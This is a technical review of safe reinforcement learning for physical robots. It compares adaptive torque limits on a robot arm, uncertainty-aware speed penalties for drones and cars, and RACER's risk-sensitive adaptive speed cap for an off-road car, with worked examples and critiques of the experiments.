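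Friction makes low limits difficult to use on this arm. All seven joints shared one torque limit, so it had to be high enough for the joint that was hardest to move. A constant limit below 1.3 N·m would have met the damage constraint but might not have moved the arm, so there may have been no workable fixed low limit. The adaptive rule also could not start as cautiously as it usually does. After a bad batch, it could have lowered the limit back below 1.8 N·m, and it is unclear whether the arm could have kept swirling the cup at that level.

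### The almond test

For the last experiment, Held and colleagues filled the cup with almonds and ran the arm for 10,000 timesteps (8.3 minutes), both with their adaptive torque limit and with no limit. They repeated the experiment five times. The arm dropped 7.8 almonds on average with the adaptive limit and 18.2 without a limit. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning a gap this large would arise less than one time in twenty if the limit had no effect.

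That is a reduction of 57%, from one almond every 27 seconds to one every 64. It is the best evidence in the paper, because it is based on a count of actual failures and does not assume that damage is proportional to torque. The test lasted only ten thousand timesteps, or ten batches, so if the policy was updating as usual, the test covered the beginning of training on the new machine, when failures matter most here.

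The adaptive limit was again compared with a high setting, in this case no limit at all. Over ten batches, a limit that starts at 1.8 N·m can grow to at most 2.8 N·m, so the adaptive arm was weaker than an unlimited one throughout. An arm with a constant limit of 1.8 N·m might have spilled as few almonds, or fewer. The result supports limiting torque early in training, but it doesn't show that adapting the limit works better than keeping it constant.

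The unlimited runs may also have a smaller problem. The policy network takes the torque limit as an input, and Held and colleagues do not say what value it received when there was no limit. If that value was outside the range used in pre-training, this may also have made the arm handle the cup worse.

The test also did not measure how damage depends on torque. The arm may have spilled fewer almonds because it tipped the cup less often, or because it moved more gently when it did. Held and colleagues expected both effects. Counting the almonds lost per violation at several torque limits would have separated the two effects and shown whether the worst spills really grow in proportion to the limit.

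### What came after

Held and colleagues presented the rule at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2017. No later experiment appears to have reused it or tested it on another machine. Researchers kept working on the same problem, how to move a policy safely into a new environment, but they mostly tried to make failures rarer.

*SATA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later system in mechanical terms, but it raises torque limits as training progresses, without measuring failures. It trained a policy that outputs torques directly for a four-legged robot. It raised the limits in simulation to make exploration easier, and the finished policy then ran on the robot without further training.

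Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained an ensemble of models on varied simulated environments before the agent entered a new one. Their system, CARL, uses the ensemble to predict many possible outcomes of each plan. One version scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards. Another subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe. In four simulated tasks, including driving a wider car than the ones in pre-training, CARL earned more reward with fewer catastrophes than the other learning methods they tried. Unlike the torque rule, CARL can estimate risk before its first action in the new environment, without needing a batch of failures first. But the estimate is useful only if the new environment is similar enough to the old ones for the predictions to hold.

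Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained one policy to do the task and a second to keep the robot from falling. A third network estimates how safe the robot is and switches between them. In a new environment, the robot begins with the protective policy alone. After each safe trial, the method lowers the safety level at which the protective policy takes over, until the robot has an unsafe trial. It then does the same with the level at which the task policy resumes. The search therefore causes at most two unsafe trials.

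They measured how much caution reduced performance, which the torque-limit experiments did not. On four simulated legged robots, a less cautious search for the two switching levels scored 10% to 26% higher, but with between 7 and 10 failed trials on average. They also compared their method with constrained policy optimization, which Held had helped to develop and which had the lowest score on three of the four robots. This comparison does not test how well constrained policy optimization adapts, because they did not let it continue learning in the new environment. They did not include the torque-limit rule in the comparison.

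Yu and colleagues' method relies on the protective policy coping with unfamiliar physics. They checked this on three robots, where the protective policy stayed safe for 75% to 100% of a full episode, compared with 15% to 30% for the task policy. They counted gentle and hard falls equally as unsafe trials, so a torque limit might still reduce the damage from the remaining falls.

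## A robot that slows down where it cannot predict collisions

Held and colleagues' torque limit was the same in every situation and changed only between batches of trials. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) had a drone and a small car adjust their speed at every step, according to how well they could predict collisions from the current camera image. The robot has to crash to learn what the moments before a crash look like, so the method aims to make those crashes happen at low speed.

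### Estimating the chance of a collision

At each step, the robot compares a fixed list of short plans, each a sequence of H velocity commands. It carries out the first command of the cheapest plan and then plans again, a technique called model-predictive control. A neural network estimates the probability that a plan leads to a collision within its H steps:

P_θ(COLL | x_t, u_t:t+H, o_t) = L(E[f_θ(x_t, u_t:t+H, o_t)]), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)).

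Here o_t is the camera image, u_t:t+H is the plan, x_t is the robot's state and θ is the set of network weights. The logistic function L turns the raw output f, which can be any number, into a probability. An output of 0 becomes 0.5, and an output of −2 becomes 0.12. In the experiments, the network received only the image and the plan, not x_t.

E[f] is an average because two things make f vary. First, Kahn and colleagues train an ensemble by bootstrapping, which means they train each network on examples drawn at random from the full dataset, with repeats, so each network misses about 37% of the examples. Second, they use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. They run every network several times and use the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Dropout takes little computation but tends to underestimate the uncertainty, and a robot that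 must decide in real time can run only a few networks.

The planner uses a risk-averse probability, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

P̃_θ(COLL | x_t, u_t:t+H, o_t) = L(E[f_θ] + λ_STD √Var[f_θ]).

The designer chooses λ_STD, and setting it to 0 ignores uncertainty. The method adds the uncertainty term before applying the logistic function because that function flattens large differences. For example, if two networks output −10 and −4, their probabilities are 0.00005 and 0.018, so they appear to agree. Adding two standard deviations to the mean raw output and then converting to a probability gives 0.27, while doing the same with the probabilities themselves gives only 0.027.

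### How the cost sets the speed

The cost of a collision grows with the square of the speed, as kinetic energy does:

C_COLL(x_t) = λ_COLL ‖VEL_t‖².

The planner multiplies this by the risk-averse probability and adds the cost of doing the task badly:

C(x_t+H, u_t+H) ≈ C_TASK(x_t+H, u_t+H) + P̃_θ(COLL | x_t, u_t:t+H, o_t) · C_COLL(x_t+H).

Suppose a car should drive at 1.2 m/s and its task cost is the difference between its speed and that target. It can plan to drive at either 0.3 or 1.2 m/s. Let λ_COLL be 2, λ_STD be 1 and the mean output be −2 for both plans. Early on, the networks disagree and the standard deviation is 2. After more driving in similar places, the standard deviation falls to 0.3.

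| Standard deviation | Risk-averse probability | Cost at 0.3 m/s | Cost at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.99 | 0 + 1.44 = 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.93 | 0 + 0.44 = 0.44 |

The car first chooses the low speed and later the high one, although its average prediction does not change. A planner that ignored uncertainty would use a probability of 0.12 throughout and choose 1.2 m/s from the start.

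If the car could pick any speed, the cheapest would be 1 / (2 λ_COLL P̃), up to the target. That is 0.5 m/s at a standard deviation of 2, 0.93 m/s at 1, and the full 1.2 m/s once the standard deviation falls below about 0.67. The speed is inversely proportional to the estimated risk, much as Held and colleagues' torque limit is inversely proportional to the predicted failure rate. (The example simplifies one thing. A slow plan covers less ground, so its collision probability would normally be lower, which favours caution further.)

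Unlike the torque limit, this penalty does not cap the speed. If the designer weights the task cost 50% more heavily, the two speeds in the first row have the same total cost, and with any more weight the car drives at 1.2 m/s while its networks still disagree. Since P̃ never exceeds 1, the penalty for driving at 1.2 m/s never exceeds 2.88, so a task worth more than that outweighs any degree of uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extends the method to moving pedestrians and states that the designer must choose the weights so that the predicted collision cost outweighs the cost of reaching the goal late. With its weights of 25 for collision and 2 for delay, a collision predicted with certainty is penalized as much as 12.5 seconds of delay.

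The speed penalty also depends on the state. A car can drive at 1.2 m/s along a corridor it has learned, then slow to 0.5 m/s when it turns into an unfamiliar one. A single speed limit would have to suit both corridors. The robot retrains its networks only after a round of trials, but the uncertainty they estimate can rise as soon as the camera view changes.

### The drone and car experiments

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a real quadrotor and a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. The collision network was small, with two layers of 40 units, and the images were only 16 by 16 pixels for the drones and 32 by 18 for the car.

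| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Length of each plan | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Plans compared at each step | 190 | 190 | 49 |
| Rounds of training | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Trials per round | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Repeats of each experiment | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Networks in the ensemble | 50 | 5 | 5 |

In simulation, the drone had to fly past a single cylinder. With λ_STD at 0, it came close to the target speed by the end but had high-speed crashes along the way. Higher values led to fewer and slower crashes, but also to slower learning. With the highest values, the drone never reached the target speed.

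That could happen simply because any extra penalty makes a drone fly slowly. To check, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed the task far worse. Raising λ_COLL while ignoring uncertainty also did not reduce crashes, probably because λ_COLL multiplies the predicted probability and so has little effect where the network wrongly predicts almost no risk.

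The constant of 100 is the closest thing in these experiments to a fixed low speed limit. It goes inside the logistic function, so it pushes P̃ to almost exactly 1 for any plausible output. The drone then receives the full collision penalty whatever its camera shows, and flies slowly everywhere. This protected the drone during training, but using real uncertainty gave better performance for the same level of safety. However, the constants were ten times apart, and Kahn and colleagues did not test a plain speed cap, such as 0.3 m/s, so a well-chosen fixed limit might have done better than any of the constants.

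The real drone had to fly around one obstacle. The drone started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. With λ_STD at 2, the drone had substantially fewer collisions than with λ_STD at 0, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse. In one run that Kahn and colleagues illustrate, the drone flew slowly and safely in the first round. By the second, the estimated risk had fallen enough to permit more speed, and the drone sped up and hit the obstacle. In the third, it flew past the obstacle fast.

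The car is the better test of actual harm because its collisions were real and happened at whatever speed it was going. Switches on its front bumper recorded the impacts. It had no demonstrations to learn from. With λ_STD at 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ_STD at 0. Both versions ended up at similar speeds and completed almost 70% of their final trials without a collision. The reduction is modest, and with only two runs of each version, it could be partly due to chance.

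These counts cover all of training, so they don't show how much the uncertainty term helped at the start. It may have helped very little on the car's first trials. With no data, the five networks differed only in their random starting weights and dropout, so their disagreement carried no information about the room. If an untrained network's output is near 0, as is common, the predicted collision probability is about 0.5 even with λ_STD at 0, which alone would favour low speeds. The uncertainty estimate probably becomes more useful a little later, when the robot has seen some places but not others.

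### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Kahn and colleagues warn that their method depends strongly on the uncertainty estimate. If the estimate is too high, the robot stays slow, and they suggest this as one reason for the real drone's weak final performance. The other reason they suggest is that the planner never deliberately looks for a better strategy, so the robot can settle for a poor one. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only five networks. Leaving dropout aside, the standard deviation of five random draws is typically off by about a third.

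Lütjens and colleagues found in simulation that a constant penalty on uncertainty could make training fail. Their agent started close to an obstacle that blocked the way to its goal. It got stuck in a bad strategy, and 80% of the runs ended in a collision. When they instead started with a large reward for uncertainty and gradually turned it into a penalty, the agent explored more and learned to get around the obstacle. This schedule is the reverse of starting cautiously, and it would send a real robot towards the situations it could predict least well during early training, when it would fail most.

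An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. Suppose the car in the earlier example approaches a glass door, and every network has learned to associate such a view with open space. The mean output is −4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so P̃ is 0.024, and the car would drive at full speed even if λ_COLL were ten times higher.

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, measured how often this kind of failure happens. They trained collision predictors on 53,018 short drives by a remote-controlled car in one building, then tested them on 29,138 recorded drives in another building with different corridors, floors and walls. The system called for human help when its predicted time to collision, minus a multiple of the standard deviation, fell below two seconds. They assumed that help always prevented the crash.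 Raising the multiple made the system safer, but the car drove itself less of the time.

| Predictor | Crashes averted, car autonomous 90% of the time | Crashes averted, car autonomous 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, no uncertainty | 50.7% | 85.3% |
| Dropout | 56.8% | 82.0% |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 65.2% | 89.6% |

The ensemble was clearly better than a single network, which supports the basic idea. But it still missed about a third of the crashes at 90% autonomy and about one in ten at 50%. The form of dropout tested did worse than the single network at that setting. The same group also tried translating each unfamiliar image into several similar images of the training building, so that the networks received only familiar views. For the ensemble, this raised the share of crashes caught at 50% autonomy to 91.4% but lowered it at 90% autonomy to 64.0%.

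McAllister and colleagues explain that the networks learn only how to handle images from the training building. More examples from that building would make the networks agree more closely without making them right about other places. If a robot speeds up when its networks agree, data from one place can therefore make it drive faster in another where it is no safer. The test did not include Kahn and colleagues' speed penalty, which might have made some of the missed crashes gentler.

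The robot can also fail to detect new behaviour in obstacles. Lütjens and colleagues measured uncertainty using five networks with twenty dropout passes each. It rose from 0.36 in familiar conditions to 0.82 when they added sensor noise, and to 2.41 when they hid the obstacle's position. It did not rise significantly when they replaced the cooperative moving obstacles from training with ones that would not give way. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the networks' inputs may have resembled those from training, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines at a distance.

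Later designers have tried to train uncertainty estimates specifically for use in planning. *MonoMPC* (2025), a navigation method for robots with a single camera, addresses the problem that a learned collision model can be overconfident or underconfident depending on its training. A wide spread of predicted distances to an obstacle can make a clear path look dangerous, so the training aims for zero estimated risk on clear paths. This corrects errors on labelled examples but doesn't by itself make the estimates reliable in a new building.

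### Speed regulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the idea of penalizing risky states more at high speed. Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) applied it to a full-size off-road vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*. Their planner predicts a range of positions, headings and speeds for each plan, calculates a penalty at nine points in that range, and uses the highest. The penalty for hitting an obstacle rises with speed. An earlier version of their software used hand-written rules to lower the speed limit near hazards, but they found these rules hard to tune and too cautious. They report that the new planner drives faster and more safely.

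Gibson and colleagues still kept a few speed limits, because errors in the perceived terrain could make the vehicle drive too aggressively on slopes covered in vegetation. For example, as the vehicle's sideways tilt increases from 0.15 to 0.3 radians (about 9 to 17 degrees), the limit falls from 6 to 2 m/s. These limits are penalties for exceeding a speed, not hard caps. Their model mainly estimates how unpredictable the vehicle's motion is, averaged over the terrain in its training data, rather than epistemic uncertainty, so it helps a trained vehicle more than one in early training.

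*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an adaptive limit during learning. Its all-terrain vehicle measures how rough the ride is at each speed and uses this to set a maximum speed for every cell of a map. The limit rises if the vehicle is driving near it and the ride is much smoother than the user requires, and falls if the ride is too rough. The adjustment appears to add a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the predicted speed, so uncertainty lets the vehicle try higher speeds, whereas in Kahn and colleagues' cost it slows the robot down. Separate rules keep the vehicle away from trees and unfamiliar objects, where trying a higher speed could be disastrous.

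With the higher of two roughness settings, the vehicle averaged 3.8 m/s on its first lap of a test course and between 4.5 and 4.8 m/s on the next four. The safety driver intervened twice on the first lap and twice in total on the other four. An older system with a constant target speed averaged about 4 m/s and needed 19 interventions in five laps, three of them on the first. Speed control explains only part of the gap, because the two systems also map the terrain differently. The first-lap difference of two interventions against three is too small to show much about early training.

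Perception can also set a hard cap on speed. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives a maximum speed of D/κ, where D is the distance at which an obstacle might appear and κ is the number of times the robot must observe it before reaching it. Less reliable perception requires a higher κ and therefore a lower speed, regardless of the task reward. With D at 4 metres, κ at 3 and about 3 seconds per observation, the cap is about 0.44 m/s. In practice, the robot's top speed was already set at 0.35 m/s, and this determined how many observations were feasible.

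Several recent systems predict or avoid collisions without slowing down. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) uses a collision network with dropout to compare a flying robot's possible movements, much as Kahn and colleagues did. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) builds on later work by the same group. Its drone compares 256 movements that all have the same forward speed, so it can steer or climb in response to risk but cannot choose a slower plan. A separate safety layer blocks dangerous commands. The drone completed 12 of 15 flights through very dense undergrowth, while an earlier system completed 5 of 15 comparable flights.

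The drone in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise stayed close to its target speed of 3, 5 or 7 m/s as the researchers added obstacles. In *DUGM-R* (2026), a recovery behaviour triggered by risk cut a ground robot's collision rate from 25.6% to 13.3% without consistently lowering its speed. Another planner in the comparison had an even lower collision rate but ran out of time in 61.1% of trials. These results come from trained systems, which can keep their speed up because they can steer onto a safer path. They don't show that a robot that has just started learning could do the same.

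Newer collision models may also need fewer crashes to learn from. The model in *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) predicts the robot's clearance from nearby obstacles, whereas Kahn and colleagues' network predicts whether the robot will crash. Clearance labels are easier to obtain, and the designers can generate them for paths the robot never took. A robot trained this way could learn that a path is dangerous without hitting anything, at least where its designers can measure the distances.

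## A speed limit that rises as the car's predictions become certain

Kahn and colleagues' penalty slowed the robot in unfamiliar places, but a large enough reward for speed could outweigh it. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), a learning system for a small off-road car, caps the car's speed instead. The cap starts low and rises for as long as the system predicts that going faster would improve even the bad outcomes. Stachowicz and Levine also counted failures with only the adaptive limit removed, so their results show how much the limit contributed.

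### Predicting a range of returns

An ordinary critic predicts only the expected return, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose driving fast over a bump returns 100 if the car stays upright and 0 if it rolls over, and it rolls over 5% of the time. The expected return is 95. Driving slowly returns 90 every time, so an agent that maximises the expected return will drive fast.

RACER's critic instead predicts the whole distribution of returns, Z(s, a), for taking action a in state s. The network divides the possible returns into bins and gives each bin a probability, so it can predict a small peak at 0 and a large one at 100, which a single bell curve cannot do.

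The critic learns by comparing its prediction with a target,

r + γZ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the car has just received and Z(s′, a′) is the distribution that the critic predicts for the next state and action. The returns in the target usually fall between bins, so the algorithm splits their probability between the neighbouring ones. If the bins are ten apart, a return of 53 counts 70% towards the bin at 50 and 30% towards the bin at 60. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the target and the prediction.

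### The worst tenth of outcomes

RACER judges each action by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A number α sets this fraction, but Stachowicz and Levine's text describes an average over the worst α of outcomes, while their algorithm averages over the worst 1 − α. Their experiments follow the algorithm, where setting α to 0 gives the ordinary mean and the car becomes more cautious as α approaches 1. The formulas below also follow the algorithm, so α = 0.9 means the worst tenth.

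For the fast drive over the bump, the calculation goes as follows:

1. List the returns from worst to best with their running total of probability: 0.05 at a return of 0, and 1 at a return of 100.
2. Cap the running totals at 1 − α = 0.1, which gives 0.05 and 0.1.
3. Divide by 0.1, which gives 0.5 and 1.
4. Take the differences, which are 0.5 and 0.5. Half of the worst tenth consists of rollovers and half of safe drives.
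5. Average the returns with these weights: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.

The 5% chance of a rollover lowers the mean by 5 points and the CVaR by 50. The slow drive has a CVaR of 90, so it now ranks first. (The published algorithm takes the differences of the uncapped totals in step 4, which would just give the mean again. This looks like a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the capped version.)

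In this example, CVaR can't be used to distinguish between rollover chances of 10% or more. At any such chance, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of rollovers, so the CVaR is 0 whether the chance is 10% or 50%.

The policy learns by adjusting its actions to raise their CVaR. This approximates maximising the CVaR of a whole run, which would require the policy to keep track of the reward it had already earned, because how much risk it should take depends on how well the run has gone so far. RACER uses only the future return from the current state, which lets it learn from stored data and makes training on a real car practical.

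### How disagreement lowers the CVaR

RACER trains an ensemble of critics and pools their predictions with equal weights. Each critic learns from a target based on a delayed copy of itself, so its errors do not spread directly to the others.

Suppose that four of five critics predict a return of 100 with certainty, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of a rollover, which returns 0. RACER pools the five distributions, which gives a 10% chance of a rollover. The pooled mean is 90, but the CVaR at α = 0.9 is 0 because the rollovers predicted by the fifth critic make up the entire worst tenth. Calculating a separate CVaR for each critic and averaging them would have given 80.

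Stachowicz and Levine state this as a theorem. For N critics with distributions Z_i and a pooled distribution Ẑ,

CVaR_α(Ẑ) ≤ (1/N) Σ CVaR_α(Z_i).

Combining the worst tenth of each critic's outcomes gives a tenth of the pooled outcomes, and its average is the right-hand side. The worst tenth of the pool cannot have a higher average than any other tenth, so the inequality is correct, although the proof in the paper's appendix treats the pool as a weighted sum of returns, which is a different quantity.

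A second theorem shows that the extra caution from pooling is at most the average distance between the pool's worst tenth and each critic's worst tenth. This is the earth mover's distance, the minimum total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. If the critics agree about the worst outcomes, pooling adds no extra caution.

The converse does not hold, because critics can disagree without creating any gap. Stachowicz and Levine give a counterexample with α = 0.5, in which one critic predicts returns of 100 or 50 with equal probability and another predicts 100 or −50 with equal probability. Their separate CVaRs are 50 and −50, which average 0. The worst half of the pooled predictions contains equal shares of 50 and −50, so its CVaR is also 0. Stachowicz and Levine also found that the gap tracked disagreement closely in randomly generated ensembles of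 three smooth distributions, but trained critics may disagree in other ways.

Shortly before the car rolled over in one simulation, only one critic predicted a substantial chance of failure. As intended, the CVaR fell sharply even though the mean return stayed high. If every critic had predicted a low chance of failure, the CVaR would have stayed high too. The collision predictors had the same problem in a new building, where they agreed on the wrong answer.

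### Keeping untried speeds uncertain

Critics that have never seen data from high speeds might still agree about them by chance. To prevent this, RACER adds two terms to the critic's training loss:

loss = KL loss + H(Z(s, a_limited)) − H(Z(s, a_raw)).

a_raw is the action that the policy outputs, and a_limited is the action after the limit is applied. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the bins, which is zero if one bin has all the probability and highest if every bin has an equal share. Training lowers the loss, so these terms make the predictions narrower at permitted speeds and wider at speeds above the limit. If the policy's action is well inside the limit, a_raw and a_limited are almost the same and the terms nearly cancel.

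Wide predictions have a low CVaR. If the critic spreads its probability evenly over returns of 0, 10, ..., 100, the mean is 50 but the CVaR at α = 0.9 is about 1.

This makes the critic pessimistic about untried speeds, but it does not measure how little the critic has learned about them. The loss treats every action above the limit as unfamiliar, even if the car drove at that speed before the limit fell. Below the limit, the entropy term pushes the critic towards confidence even where the outcome is random. The critic could therefore understate a 5% chance of a rollover, although the KL loss pulls the prediction back towards the data.

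### How the limit rises

The car's actions are a steering command and a target speed. RACER keeps the target speed between v⁻ and v⁺ with a soft clip, which it takes from Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues, in *FastRLAP*, an earlier system for training the same kind of car:

v = η · tanh((a − μ) / η) + μ, where η = (v⁺ − v⁻)/2 and μ = (v⁺ + v⁻)/2.

Here a is the speed that the policy outputs, v is the speed sent to the motor controller, μ is the middle of the permitted range and η is half its width. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1, so v never quite reaches the limit.

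| Policy's output (m/s) | Speed sent, limit of 2 m/s | Speed sent, limit of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2.0 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
| 3.0 | 1.96 | 2.64 |

The lower bound is 0 in both cases. Raising the limit barely changes what happens at low speeds, so the car can keep using what it learned at those speeds. This reduces a problem with Held and colleagues' torque limit, where changing the limit could be like switching to a different machine.

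The soft clip also gives training a usable slope, because any small change in the policy's output slightly changes the motor's command. A hard clip sends the motor the same command for all outputs beyond the limit, so small changes there provide no information for training.

After each batch of learning, RACER moves v⁺ in the direction that raises the CVaR, averaged over states stored from earlier driving:

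new v⁺ = v⁺ + ρ · average of [∂CVaR_α/∂v · ∂v/∂v⁺],

where ρ is a small step size. (The published formula says to maximise the negative of the CVaR, which would favour worse outcomes. The minus sign makes sense if the formula is a loss to minimise.) The first derivative is the change in CVaR from driving slightly faster. The second is the effect of the limit on the car's speed, and differentiating the soft clip gives

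∂v/∂v⁺ = ½[1 + tanh x − (1 + x)(1 − tanh² x)], with x = (a − μ)/η.

This is 0 if the policy's output is in the middle of the range, 0.46 if it is exactly at the limit, and close to 1 if it is far beyond the limit. The limit therefore responds mainly to states in which the policy's output is at or beyond it.

Suppose the limit is 1 m/s. At that speed, a safe run returns 100, a rollover returns 0, and the pooled chance of a rollover is 1%, so the CVaR at α = 0.9 is 90. At 1.2 m/s, a safe run would return 120. If the critics' predictions for that speed vary widely and the pooled chance of a rollover is 3%, the CVaR is 84 and the limit stays at 1 m/s. An agent that maximised the mean would speed up, because its expected return would rise from 99 to 116. As the car gathers data near the limit, the critics' predictions may converge on a 1% chance of a rollover at 1.2 m/s. The CVaR there is then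 108, and the limit rises.

The example also shows that RACER does not set a fixed level of acceptable risk. The CVaR at 1.2 m/s exceeds 90 whenever the chance of a rollover is below 2.5%, so the limit can rise even if the predicted risk more than doubles. Held and colleagues' rule would lower the limit if the failure rate rose, however much reward the robot could gain.

### One limit for the whole course

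Although the critics assess each state separately, v⁺ is a single number shared by all states. Suppose that driving faster would raise the CVaR by 1 unit in the three quarters of stored states that are on a straight, and lower it by 2 units in the rest, which are on a bend. If the policy drives equally close to the limit in both places, the average change is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, and the limit rises everywhere.

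The policy then has to slow down for the bend by itself. It has a reason to, because it learns from the same CVaR, and once it chooses a speed well below the limit, the bend has little influence on v⁺. But the limit gives no extra protection in a particular place that looks dangerous, whereas Kahn and colleagues' speed penalty could change from one camera image to the next.

The average can also be out of date, because many stored states come from earlier, slower driving, and a car at higher speeds may reach states that are rare in the data. RACER updates the limit in small steps, so the policy would have to handle a sudden danger.

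### Failures in simulation

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on two simulated off-road courses, one flat and one bumpy, where the car failed if it rolled over. They also used the half-cheetah, a standard simulated runner with two legs, which failed if it did not stay upright. Each version trained for 250,000 steps with five random seeds. A failure ended the episode with no further reward.

The baselines included Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that the small walking robot used. One version of SAC added a penalty with an adjustable weight, as in the Lagrangian method. Another rejected actions that a safety critic, a network trained to predict failure, rated too dangerous.

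| Method | Flat: failures | Flat: final speed (m/s) | Bumpy: failures | Bumpy: final speed (m/s) | Cheetah: failures | Cheetah: final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 ± 35 | 5.87 | 363 ± 56 | 4.23 | 152 ± 31 | 7.67 |
| SAC with penalty | 273 ± 39 | 5.93 | 315 ± 14 | 4.24 | 80 ± 38 | 7.45 |
| SAC with safety critic | 245 ± 34 | 5.91 | 265 ± 86 | 3.99 | 63 ± 68 | 5.12 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 ± 9 | 6.92 | 152 ± 35 | 4.67 | 26 ± 6 | 9.35 |
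| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 ± 17 | 6.10 | 165 ± 29 | 4.60 | 23 ± 19 | 9.49 |
| Full RACER | 69 ± 4 | 6.81 | 100 ± 9 | 4.59 | 11 ± 12 | 9.61 |

The adaptive limit reduced failures by 36% on flat ground, 34% on bumpy ground and 58% for the cheetah. These differences are about 9, 3 and 2.5 times their standard errors, respectively, so the cheetah result is the least certain. Final speeds with and without the limit differed by less than the variation between runs, so the limit did not clearly reduce speed.

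Most of the difference came early in training. Without the limit, the car quickly learned to drive fast but often rolled over while learning. With the limit, the maximum speed rose slowly and levelled off near the top of the range. This is better evidence about early training than the torque-limit simulations, because Stachowicz and Levine counted actual failures instead of multiplying a failure rate by the limit.

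However, most of RACER's advantage over SAC came from parts other than the adaptive limit. On flat ground, RACER had 179 fewer failures than SAC even without the limit, and adding it prevented another 39. The limit accounted for about 18% of the total reduction on flat ground, 20% on bumpy ground and 11% for the cheetah. Removing the parts in a different order might give somewhat different shares.

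Without the adaptive limit, the car could use its full range of speeds from the start, which amounts to a fixed high limit. Stachowicz and Levine did not test a fixed low limit, or one that rose on a preset schedule. As with the torque limit, the car's initial caution came from the starting value the designers chose. The risk estimate could help only by controlling how fast the limit rose afterwards, and the experiments do not separate this benefit from that of starting slowly.

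The version without epistemic uncertainty had about as many failures as the version without adaptive limits. This suggests that a rising limit is not enough if the critics' estimates do not account for gaps in their data. But removing epistemic uncertainty affects the policy as well as the limit, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Counting failures per step also favours slower cars. Full RACER had one failure in about 3,600 steps on flat ground, compared with one in 2,300 without the limit. The car without the limit sped up sooner, so it probably covered more ground, and the gap might be smaller per kilometre. But slow and fast rollovers count the same, so the limit could have made failures less severe without this showing in the counts.

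The safety-critic baseline may have been less accurate than the original method because it had to learn during the main task instead of from unsafe data beforehand. Stachowicz and Levine say that RACER had far fewer failures than every baseline, but on the cheetah task MPPI, a planner that uses a learned model, averaged only 1 failure. MPPI's listed speed and variation on that task match RACER's exactly, so the entry may contain a copying error. MPPI did much worse on the driving tasks, with 1,000 failures on flat ground and 2,570 on bumpy ground, both extrapolated from 25,000 steps.

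RACER's final policy was also faster than SAC's. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare failures produce large errors in an ordinary critic, and that a critic with fewer failures to fit can predict other returns more accurately. This may explain part of the gap with SAC, but it does not fit the comparison of RACER with and without adaptive limits, where reducing failures from 108 to 69 on flat ground did not make the final policy faster.

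Performance also depended on α. A value of 0.9 gave fewer failures and a higher speed than the ordinary mean, but performance fell sharply at 0.95 and above. An engineer who switched from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth for extra safety could end up with a much slower car.

### Twenty minutes on a real car

For the physical test, Stachowicz and Levine trained a tenth-scale car outdoors on a figure-eight course. The car used satellite positioning and motion sensors. Its reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint. They compared RACER with FastRLAP, which uses a version of SAC, over about 20 minutes of driving.

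| | FastRLAP | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time (s) | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Final speed (m/s) | 2.92 | 3.32 |

RACER's final speed was 14% higher. Its two failures happened at low speed, while the limit was still low. Adaptive limits are meant to confine failures to low speeds in this way.

The counts are too small to support much more than that. If each of the six failures were equally likely to come from either system, RACER would have two or fewer about 34% of the time, and neither of the two high-speed failures 25% of the time. The paper's introduction says that RACER cut failures by more than half, but the table shows a reduction of exactly half.

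The physical test also compared two complete systems, RACER and FastRLAP, which differ in their critics and policy objectives as well as in RACER's speed limit. No physical run used RACER without the limit, so the evidence that the limit itself prevents failures comes only from simulation.

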